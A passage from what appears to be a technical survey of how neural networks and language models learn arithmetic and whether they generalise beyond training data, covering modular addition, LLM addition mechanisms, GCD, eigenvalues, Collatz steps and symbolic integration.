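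Progressive loss does not prevent failures in every network. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi added it to their breadth-first search network, 5 of 23 copies still failed, compared with 6 before. Their network already received its inputs again at every step, and one of those inputs triggered the failure.

Training without hints can now match the best results with them. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained networks on all 30 CLRS tasks using only final answers. A single network for all the tasks averaged 97.2% at 64 items. The best earlier model, which used hints on some tasks, averaged 96.6%. Choosing between two designs for each task raised the average to 98.0%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. The original choices averaged 94.8%.

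One of the two designs carries a state of real numbers from step to step, while the other rebuilds its state at every step from the input and a set of yes-or-no bits. The second was more accurate on depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before backing up. With the carried state, the margin between the right answer and its closest rival shrinks as the search goes deeper, until the network picks wrong answers. Three copies of that network got 76%, 88% and 97% of the nodes right in graphs of 64 nodes. Networks that rebuilt their state from bits were exact at that size. They stayed exact at 128 nodes when they had a built-in comparison of the nodes' positions, which algorithms use to decide which neighbour to visit first, but made mistakes when they had to use learned representations of those positions instead.

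## Addition, modular and ordinary

In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus, as on a clock. With modulus 5, for example, 2 + 4 = 1. There are only p² possible questions with modulus p, so researchers can test a trained network on all of them. Small transformers trained on this task are a well-known example of networks learning an algorithm nobody programmed, but the usual experiment includes no distribution shift. Ordinary addition has no largest number, so researchers can always test a network on longer sums than those it was trained on.

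### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

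The network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a by cos wa and sin wa, does the same for b, and combines them using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then uses these two values to give each candidate answer c the score

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

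The score is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

On the five-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 72°. Adding 2 and 4 means adding 144° and 288°, which makes 432°, or a full turn plus 72°.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The right answer, 1, gets the highest score. Starting again from zero takes no extra step, because 432° and 72° have the same sine and cosine.

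With modulus 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could make a neighbour score higher. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss. Keeping only these five reduced the loss by 70%, so the network's other computations were slightly harmful.

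The algorithm also formed long before test accuracy rose. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the five frequencies hurt the network's answers on training pairs more and more, while its loss on held-out pairs stayed high. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and held-out accuracy jumped. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples. In networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation, held-out accuracy never jumped.

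### The Pizza algorithm

The method above, which researchers call the Clock, has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. The first used the Clock, while the second used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

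The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. The network has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint. This takes an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, and no multiplication of inputs. The resulting score is

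|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With modulus 59 and k = 1, the factor reduces the scores for numbers that differ by 29 to less than 3% of full size.

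When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only that circle and 91.4% with three circles. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so the circles correct one another's errors. The Clock network answered every pair correctly with three circles.

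Once both methods work, they give the same answers to all 3,481 questions, so no test set can separate them. Zhong and colleagues had to examine output scores and internal values instead. The difference could still matter if the networks were damaged. A Pizza network that lost a circle or some numerical precision would probably fail first on pairs that are nearly opposite, and a test with more of those pairs would make the damage look worse.

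Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used neither. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract description that covers the variants. Networks also succeed at modular multiplication, but they seemed to use a dense and confusing mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the confusion to the method of analysis. With a prime modulus, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. On a five-hour clock, the powers of 2, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, and the answer is 2. Once researchers arranged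 the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the networks' frequencies became sparse and readable.

### What a random hold-out can test

The held-out pairs in these experiments come from the same table as the training pairs. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, each number appears about 34 times in each position of the training pairs, so every held-out question is a new combination of two familiar numbers. Because the table contains every valid input, near-perfect accuracy means that the network has essentially solved the task. But it does not show that the network would stay accurate under a distribution shift, because the experiments did not include one. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (October 2026), a theory of how networks learn this task, also defines its held-out set as the rest of the table.

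Like Casper's network, Nanda and colleagues' network has no input symbols for numbers above 112. A harder test inside the table would withhold a whole region, such as all pairs of numbers above 60.

When a network adds many numbers at once, its test inputs can differ substantially from its training inputs. Suppose it must add eight numbers modulo 113. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), such tasks are so hard that without easier examples even the training loss may not fall within a practical amount of computing. One effective remedy is to train on inputs in which many of the numbers are zero, then test on numbers drawn uniformly. In the test, 93% of inputs contain no zeros. The paper proves that nearly all of any error on these inputs must appear as a gap between training and test scores. A good test score therefore shows that the network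 can handle a kind of input that was rare in training.

A random hold-out can be just as weak for ordinary addition. In column addition, each step turns two digits and an incoming carry into an output digit and a new carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 local rules. For *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) wrote a simple program that collects the local rules found in training sums and reuses them. A second version also treats a + b and b + a as the same sum. Neither version is a neural network, so their scores measure how hard each test is.

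| What the two-digit test withholds | Collected rules | With a + b = b + a |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of sums | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of final digits | 0% | 85% |
| Certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70% |
| Sums with sustained carrying | 0% | 0% |
| One order of certain pairs | 9% | 100% |

A network could pass the random test with a list of 200 cases. The other tests require it to fill in missing cases, which is much closer to what people mean by learning addition.

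### Heuristics or trigonometry in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, which they split into chunks called tokens. In many models, a number such as 226 is a single token, so the model can answer a short sum by producing one token, without writing out the column addition. Three groups of researchers examined how this works and described it differently.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied all four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using numbers small enough to be single tokens. For Llama3-8B, both numbers in the question and the answer lay between 0 and 1,000. One neuron in that model becomes active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when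 the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

The researchers first located the parts that matter, which they call a circuit. With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, the right answer kept 96% of its normalised score. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good performance, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of those neurons to a heuristic. Switching off one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other sums. The modest drop is consistent with their account that several heuristics support each answer. But they chose the types of heuristic by looking at the neurons, and they located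 the circuit using only sums that the model got right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, and half a turn corresponds to a final digit of 5. The same addition on the circle with period 100 gives 95.

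To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's representation of one number with their mathematical version of another and measured how far the score of the new answer rose. In GPT-J, substituting the helix had 86% of the effect of substituting the model's own representation. They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads copy both helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Substituting fitted formulas for the inputs of the important neurons retained about 75% of the performance. The researchers could not isolate how the layers combine the angles, so the central step is still unexplained. Their evidence for the helix of the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

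*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers approximated the model with a more readable copy made of features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. A parallel path uses something like a memorised table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked for its method, Claude described carrying the 1, as people do in school (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

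| Account | Numbers studied | Main intervention | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Operands and answers from 0 to 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Switching off neurons by type of heuristic | 96% of the right answer's normalised score, for the whole circuit |
| Helix and Clock | Operands from 0 to 99 | Inserting a fitted helix | 86% of the effect of the real representation in GPT-J |
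| Parallel paths | Operands from 0 to 99 | Suppressing or swapping features | No overall figure |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the accounts. The accounts may also describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could count as a remainder heuristic, as part of the circle with period 10, or as part of Anthropic's last-digit path. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic camps and offers a layer-by-layer account of LLaMA-3-8B to connect them.

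They do suggest different things about larger numbers. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with an answer of 4,165, whereas a circle with period 10 gives the final digit of any sum if the model can place the numbers on it. But all four periods divide 100, so 37 and 137 occupy the same point on every circle, and only their positions on the line distinguish them. Anthropic's two paths have a similar weakness, because the final digit determines the answer only if the rough estimate is within 5 of it. That is easy for sums below 200 but much harder for sums in the thousands.

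None of the three main analyses tests whether its mechanism still works on operands beyond the range studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark did look at how GPT-J represents numbers up to 360. They found a sharp break at 100 in the direction along which the representations vary most, and concluded that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A helix fitted to numbers below 100 might therefore fail just above 100. Llama3.1-8B would be convenient for this test because it represents every number up to 999 as a single token.

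Lindsey and colleagues found the last-digit mechanism in unfamiliar contexts. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical observation times, a column of costs, and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to work out the year of a journal's volume 36 from a founding date around 1960. The correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This shows that the feature affected the answer in the citation as well. But these are selected examples, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

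Two later studies also found evidence of reusable parts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that a range of models use separate circuits for different digits of the answer. Altering the circuit for the units digit changed that digit but not the tens or hundreds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for plain numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a mechanism gives grounds to trust the model on unseen examples, as long as the model keeps using it and it keeps controlling the output. A test with shifted operands would have to establish whether both conditions hold for larger numbers.

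### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, which of two lengths or masses is larger. The question involves no addition on its surface, but with logarithms the correct rule becomes a sum. For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and units of size s₁ and s₂, let

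margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers contributes 1.96 and the difference between the units contributes −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models did well when the margin was large and much worse as it approached zero. To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of variation in this preference that each of four sets of predictors explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

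| Predictor | All comparisons | Margin between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities converted to one scale | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The bottom row describes a heuristic that combines two cues, the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. In most comparisons, the cues agree or one difference is far larger than the other. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number favours the first and the larger unit favours the second, so the answer depends on the exact sizes of the differences. The model seems to compute a rough version of a sum that would give the correct answer if it were precise. Sasaki and colleagues also altered the models' activations, and found that changes aligned with the two differences changed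 the answers more effectively than changes aligned with the other candidates.

The 2% in the top row is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. When the margin is always close to zero, it barely varies, so a straight-line prediction from it cannot explain much, even for a fairly accurate model. The 76% is stronger evidence, because a model that used the correct rule would be unlikely to follow the two cues so closely. The test only makes close comparisons more common, as adding 100 does for ARC's ten-weight network, and needs no unusual numbers or units.

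### From two digits to three

Longer sums test addition more directly. Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written character by character in the form 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 local rules of column addition, so a failure on three-digit sums cannot be due to a rule missing from the training data.

With one layer and a learned encoding for each position, the networks solved 92% of the two-digit sums. Shintani then wrote the same sums with extra zeros, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056. Accuracy fell to 0.08%, although the zeros only moved digits to new positions and left the values unchanged. Position encodings designed to reflect the value of each digit did not solve the problem. Adding the three-digit layout to the training data raised accuracy on that layout to 44% but reduced accuracy on the original layout to 59%. Accuracy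 on true three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, remained at zero.

The networks were trained on two-digit addition, where the largest sum is 99 + 99 = 198. The hundreds digit of the answer is therefore always 0 or 1, and it always equals the carry from the tens column, so "write the hundreds digit" and "write the carry" both fit all the training data. The two rules give different answers for 241 + 320, where the hundreds digit is 5 and the carry is 0. The networks' outputs strongly favored the carry. Training on examples where the rules disagree reversed this bias, but training on the same amount of extra data like the original did not.

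Even so, accuracy on three-digit sums rose only to between 2% and 5%, because the networks now combined correct first digits with the wrong last digits. Adding examples that taught the two parts together raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control with the same number of extra examples. A slightly larger network made most of its remaining errors in the tens digit alone, and a final set of targeted examples raised its accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

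These repairs explain the failure but do not show generalisation from two digits to three, since each adds examples aimed at the problem. The networks are also tiny, and even the best one-layer network missed 8% of the sums in its training data. Large language models may fail for other reasons. Still, the experiment shows that different faults can produce the same accuracy. A score near zero could result from an unfamiliar layout, a wrong rule for one digit, or a failure to combine correct parts, and the network had all three problems in turn.

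A language model can also write out its working before it answers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested one model at two stages of its training, using 64 two-digit and 36 four-digit sums. With written reasoning, the model solved 90 of the 100 sums at the earlier stage and 97 at the later one. The written steps clearly influenced the answers. Attempts to control the carry by changing internal activations were less successful, although the paper notes that this does not mean the network lacks information about carries.

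### One local rule, repeated

Column addition uses the same rule in every column, so a network could learn that rule once and apply it everywhere. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) built a network in which each position takes input only from its neighbours and all positions use the same learned rule. After every step, the network rounds its internal values to one of a few fixed symbols, much as Mylonas and Spyropoulos's sorting network does with its labels. It stops when a further step changes nothing.

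Such a network could add the binary numbers 0111 (7) and 0001 (1) by having each column add its two bits and the carry that the column to its right produced one step earlier.

| Step | Sum so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 |
| 4 | 1000 |
| 5 | 1000 |

The carry moves one place to the left at each step. The result is 8 at step 4 and does not change at step 5. If no carry has to move far, the network can stop much sooner.

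Wei trained a network with 99 weights on 16-bit sums in about 24 seconds and tested it on numbers of up to 1,000,000 bits. It got every bit of every test sum right. At the longest length, random sums took 22 steps, while sums like 111…1 + 1, in which the carry crosses the entire number, took 1,000,001. Long carries are so rare in random numbers that a network that could carry only 30 places would still solve nearly all random million-bit sums, so including sums with long carries made the test much stronger. According to Wei, changes to transformers' position encodings or attention have typically extended their range to only two or three times the training length.

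The comparison with transformers is uneven, however. Wei trained the network on single steps, with the correct next state as the target, so it never had to work out carrying from finished sums. The rule for one column also covers only eight combinations of two bits and a carry, and a network that gets all eight right and rounds reliably will add numbers of any length. As with the sorting network, the designers supplied the idea of repeating a local rule.

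Networks can fall short of 100% accuracy for different reasons. The leaky counters of Lan and colleagues need only more precise weights, whereas Shintani's networks needed examples in which the carry and the digit differ. Wei's argument that any accuracy below 100% proves that a network has not learned the rule at all is therefore too strong as a diagnosis.

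## Divisors, eigenvalues and Collatz steps: the effect of how examples are sampled

Shintani changed the rule that a small network used for the hundreds digit by adding examples aimed at one known fault. Other researchers have kept the task and the network the same and changed only how often each kind of example appears in training. This alone can determine which inputs a network gets right. In some cases, a network does best on a test when its training examples come from a different distribution than the test examples.

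### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 120 and 180 it is 60. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of random pairs. This figure overstates how many divisors it learned, because most random pairs have a small one. The probability that the greatest common divisor is k is 6/(π²k²), so a network that always answered 1 would score 61%. Charton therefore also counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the network got right, which in base 10 was 13.

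The 13 divisors are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100, all products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. You can tell whether one of them divides a number from the number's last digits. One digit is enough for 5, two for 4 and four for 16, but no fixed number of final digits is enough for 3 or 7. The network answers with the largest number on its list that divides both inputs. For 120 and 180 it answers 20 instead of 60, because it misses the factor of 3. For 14 and 21 it answers 1 instead of 7. This rule predicts the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It also accounts for the overall score, since adding up 6/(π²k²) over the 13 divisors k gives 84.3%.

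With more training, some networks add small primes to the list. In base 1000, one network stayed at 13 divisors for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Then, within five epochs, its accuracy on pairs with divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%, and its accuracy on multiples of 3 rose soon after. Charton compares this to a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing groups into multiples and non-multiples. The sieve is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which uses repeated division. A sieve with every prime would work for any pair, but these networks learned only the first few primes.

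Changing the training examples lengthened the list considerably.

| Training examples | Divisors up to 100 correct in base 10 | Best result in any base |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers drawn uniformly up to a million | 13 | 38 |
| Numbers drawn log-uniformly | 48 | 73 |
| Numbers and divisors both drawn log-uniformly | 65 | 91 |

Under uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000. Log-uniform sampling produces as many one-digit as six-digit numbers, and both numbers are below 100 in 11% of examples. Training on log-uniform pairs raised accuracy on uniform test pairs in base 10 to 97.6%, even though the training and test distributions no longer matched. Charton suggests that the network memorises easy cases, which helps it with hard ones. The best of these networks still answered 1 for every prime from 29 to 97.

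In the last row, Charton also made large divisors more common by sampling each divisor k with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The network learned more divisors, but its accuracy on random pairs in base 10 fell to 94.3%. In base 2 it fell to 16.5%, because the network saw too few pairs with divisor 1 to learn that answer.

With all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common, the base-10 network still grouped pairs by the divisors it could detect, but its prediction for each group kept changing. For pairs whose true divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9, it predicted 1 after one epoch, then 19 or 11, then 73, then 7. Accuracy on random pairs dropped from 81% to 6% in a single epoch, although the number of correct divisors stayed at 14.

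A network that can't tell the members of a group apart is right most often if it always predicts the most common one. With natural sampling, this is the smallest member, which is also the prediction the sieve requires. With equal sampling, the members are equally common, so small changes in the weights can determine which one the network predicts. In base 1000, a network trained with equal sampling eventually learned 95 of the 100 divisors, but was right on only 43% of pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1.

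### Eigenvalues of random matrices

An eigenvalue of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies M · v = λ · v, so multiplying by M only stretches, shrinks or flips v. A symmetric n × n matrix has n real eigenvalues. *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) trained transformers on examples to calculate these eigenvalues. The obvious way to make example matrices is to draw each entry independently from a fixed range, in this case −10 to 10.

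Independent entries give the eigenvalues a characteristic distribution. Let s be the standard deviation of the entries. The average of λ² is the sum of all the squared entries divided by n, or about σ² = n · s². The average of λ⁴ is a sum of products of four entries. Because the entries are independent and average zero, most products cancel out, except those in which entries repeat, and what remains is about 2σ⁴. Similar counting for higher powers leads to the semicircle law, which becomes exact as n grows:

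density at λ = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²), for λ between −2σ and 2σ

For the same σ, the average of λ⁴ is 3σ⁴ for a Gaussian distribution and 6σ⁴ for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. Both occasionally produce eigenvalues far from zero, which matrices with independent entries rarely have.

To make matrices with other eigenvalue distributions, Charton split a random matrix into P · D · Pᵀ, where D holds the eigenvalues, replaced the eigenvalues in D with numbers from the desired distribution, and multiplied the parts back together. The resulting matrix has the chosen eigenvalues, but its entries are no longer independent.

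A network trained to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices with independent entries was accurate to within 2% on essentially all new matrices of the same kind. It was that accurate on about a quarter of matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues and on none with only positive eigenvalues. When the entries were made 1.2 times as large, accuracy fell to 7%, although this only multiplies every eigenvalue by 1.2. ARC's networks for the second-largest number cannot fail such a test, because their design guarantees the same answer when the inputs are scaled up. Training on a wide range of scales fixed the eigenvalue network's scaling failure but left its accuracy on matrices with only positive eigenvalues at zero.

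*What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) compared seven distributions. The table gives the percentage of 5 × 5 matrices solved, with a column for each training distribution and a row for each test distribution. The "positive" versions use absolute values. Marchenko–Pastur is a distribution of positive eigenvalues that arises from the covariances of random data.

| Tested on | Trained on semicircle | Trained on uniform | Trained on Gaussian | Trained on Laplace | Trained on positive semicircle | Trained on positive Laplace | Trained on Marchenko–Pastur |
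|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian | 36 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Laplace | 39 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive semicircle | 1 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive Laplace | 5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 2 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

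Models trained with the Gaussian and Laplace distributions transferred to every test distribution. Among the distributions with both positive and negative values, the default, which uses matrices with independent entries, transferred worst. Gaussian training needed 2.4 million examples to reach 99% accuracy on the default matrices, while training on the default matrices needed 3.6 million.

Charton argues that these results rule out interpolation between memorised examples. Only 0.4% of 8 × 8 matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues have no negative eigenvalues, yet networks trained on them scored 99% or 100% on two of the three positive test sets. This is good evidence that the networks did more than look up similar cases. But 0.4% of 36 million training examples is about 140,000 positive matrices, so the networks did see some in training. Retraining without them would be a stricter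 test.

The transfer also weakens as matrices grow. On the Marchenko–Pastur test, Gaussian training gave 99% for 5 × 5 matrices, 41% for 8 × 8 and 3% for 10 × 10. The decline was smaller with Laplace training, which gave 100%, 97% and 74%.

Nobody has a full explanation of why long tails help. One idea is that they supply more hard cases. Charton tested this on matrix inversion, where the hard cases are matrices whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ greatly in size. Uniform eigenvalues produce the fewest such cases, but models trained on them transferred about as well as models trained on Gaussian and Laplace ones, which counts against the idea. More recently, *An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix* (2026) reports good results for a network that identifies a finer property of a matrix, related to repeated eigenvalues, when tested on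 matrices built by a different method from the training set.

### Collatz steps

The Collatz sequence replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even number with n/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to jump from one odd number over a run of increases and a run of halvings to the next odd number. From 7, for example, the sequence goes 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13. If there are k increases and h halvings, the answer is

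((3/2)ᵏ · (n + 1) − 1) / 2ʰ

The difficulty is that k and h depend on n. The value k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, so k is 3. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + h + 1 binary digits of n determine both k and h.

One network was trained for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10¹². Accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7% but clustered at a few levels that were the same in every base. Each network learned the pairs (k, h) one after another. It was right on over 95% of the numbers whose pair it had learned and on under 1% of the rest.

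| Accuracy | Pairs (k, h) the network has learned | Bases that ended there |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 37% | also (2, 1) | 11 |
| 55–56% | also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 5, 13, 19 and five others |
| 70–71% | also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 7, 21, 27 and eight others |
| 99.7% | nearly all pairs with k up to 8 | 24 and 32, among others |

A random odd number has the pair (k, h) with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺ʰ, which gives the levels in the table. The first pair covers a quarter of all cases, and the second adds an eighth. Networks do better in even bases because a number's last digits determine its last binary digits. This isn't true in odd bases, and it is unclear how networks using them group numbers by their binary endings. When Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks just to convert numbers between bases, only eight reached 98%.

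In most errors, the networks used the right formula with the wrong k or h. The base-27 network, for instance, had learned at most three halvings for k = 1. The number 149 goes to 224 and then takes five halvings to reach 7. By the pattern Charton and Narayanan found, the network would stop after three and answer 28, four times the correct answer. When k was above the largest value a network had learned, the network usually answered as if k had that largest value and h were 1.

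These errors resemble those in the divisor experiments. Among numbers that end in at least three 1s, half have k = 3, and half of those have h = 1. The networks treat every number in this group as having k = 3 and h = 1, the most common pair, which is the best guess for a network that can't yet divide the group further.

The base-24 network scored 99.7% but was wrong on every test number with k of 11 or more. Only about one odd number in 1,000 has such a k. On a test with k spread evenly from 1 to 16, at least three-eighths of the network's answers would be wrong.

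Charton and Narayanan tried spreading k in this way during training, while testing on ordinary random numbers. The accuracy of odd-base networks collapsed, falling from 89% to zero in base 33. A milder version, with small values of k still more common, also reduced their accuracy to almost zero. They suggest that odd-base networks need the natural imbalance to learn at all. They conclude that rebalancing at best does not help, which is a fair summary of most even bases but understates the result in base 24, where accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% and nearly all the remaining errors disappeared. However, the rebalanced training stopped at k = 16, and larger values occur in only one odd number in 65,536, so the test could hardly show whether the network handles them.

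### Symbolic integration

An integral of a function f is a function whose derivative is f. Lample and Charton (*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, 2019) trained a transformer to write integrals as strings of symbols. It solved nearly all held-out problems, and on one set of 500 it outperformed the commercial program Mathematica, which solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem.

They made problems in three ways. The forward method draws a random function and has existing software integrate it. The backward method draws a random answer and differentiates it, which always works. The third method uses integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones. Forward problems tend to be short with long answers, and backward problems tend to be long with short answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the network could propose 50 answers and a program checked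 them all.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The rules of integration are the same in every row. Lample and Charton think that the backward-trained network learned that integrating makes expressions shorter, which is false for forward problems. Mixing the methods nearly closed the gaps. The forward-trained network also solved some problems that the software used to produce its training data could not.

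In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021), Welleck, West and colleagues then tested the network trained on all three kinds. It integrated 26x⁴² correctly, but for 88x⁴² it gave 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³. It also integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly on their own but failed on their sum, although the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

| Test | Top answer wrong |
|---|---|
| A multiple of x⁴², with a coefficient up to 100 | 45.5% |
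| A multiple of a cosine, with coefficients up to 100 | 28.2% |
| Sum of two powers of x that it could integrate separately | 84.9% |
| Sum of four held-out problems that it could solve separately | 79.2% |
| Random functions with up to 35 operations, compared with 15 in training | 59.2% |

Checking more candidate answers helped, but with 50 candidates the network still failed on 70.8% of the sums of two powers. Poor search for candidates rarely caused the failures. In 91.6% of the failures on forward problems, the network assigned a lower probability to the correct answer than to its own wrong one.

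Some of these tests involve unfamiliar inputs. In a sample of the training data, 99.4% of positive integers were between 1 and 100, and failure rates approached 100% for some functions with large coefficients. But the network also fails to combine 88, a familiar number, with a familiar exponent. Welleck and colleagues suspect that there are so many possible expressions that training covers each type of problem only sparsely, and that many rules therefore fit the data.

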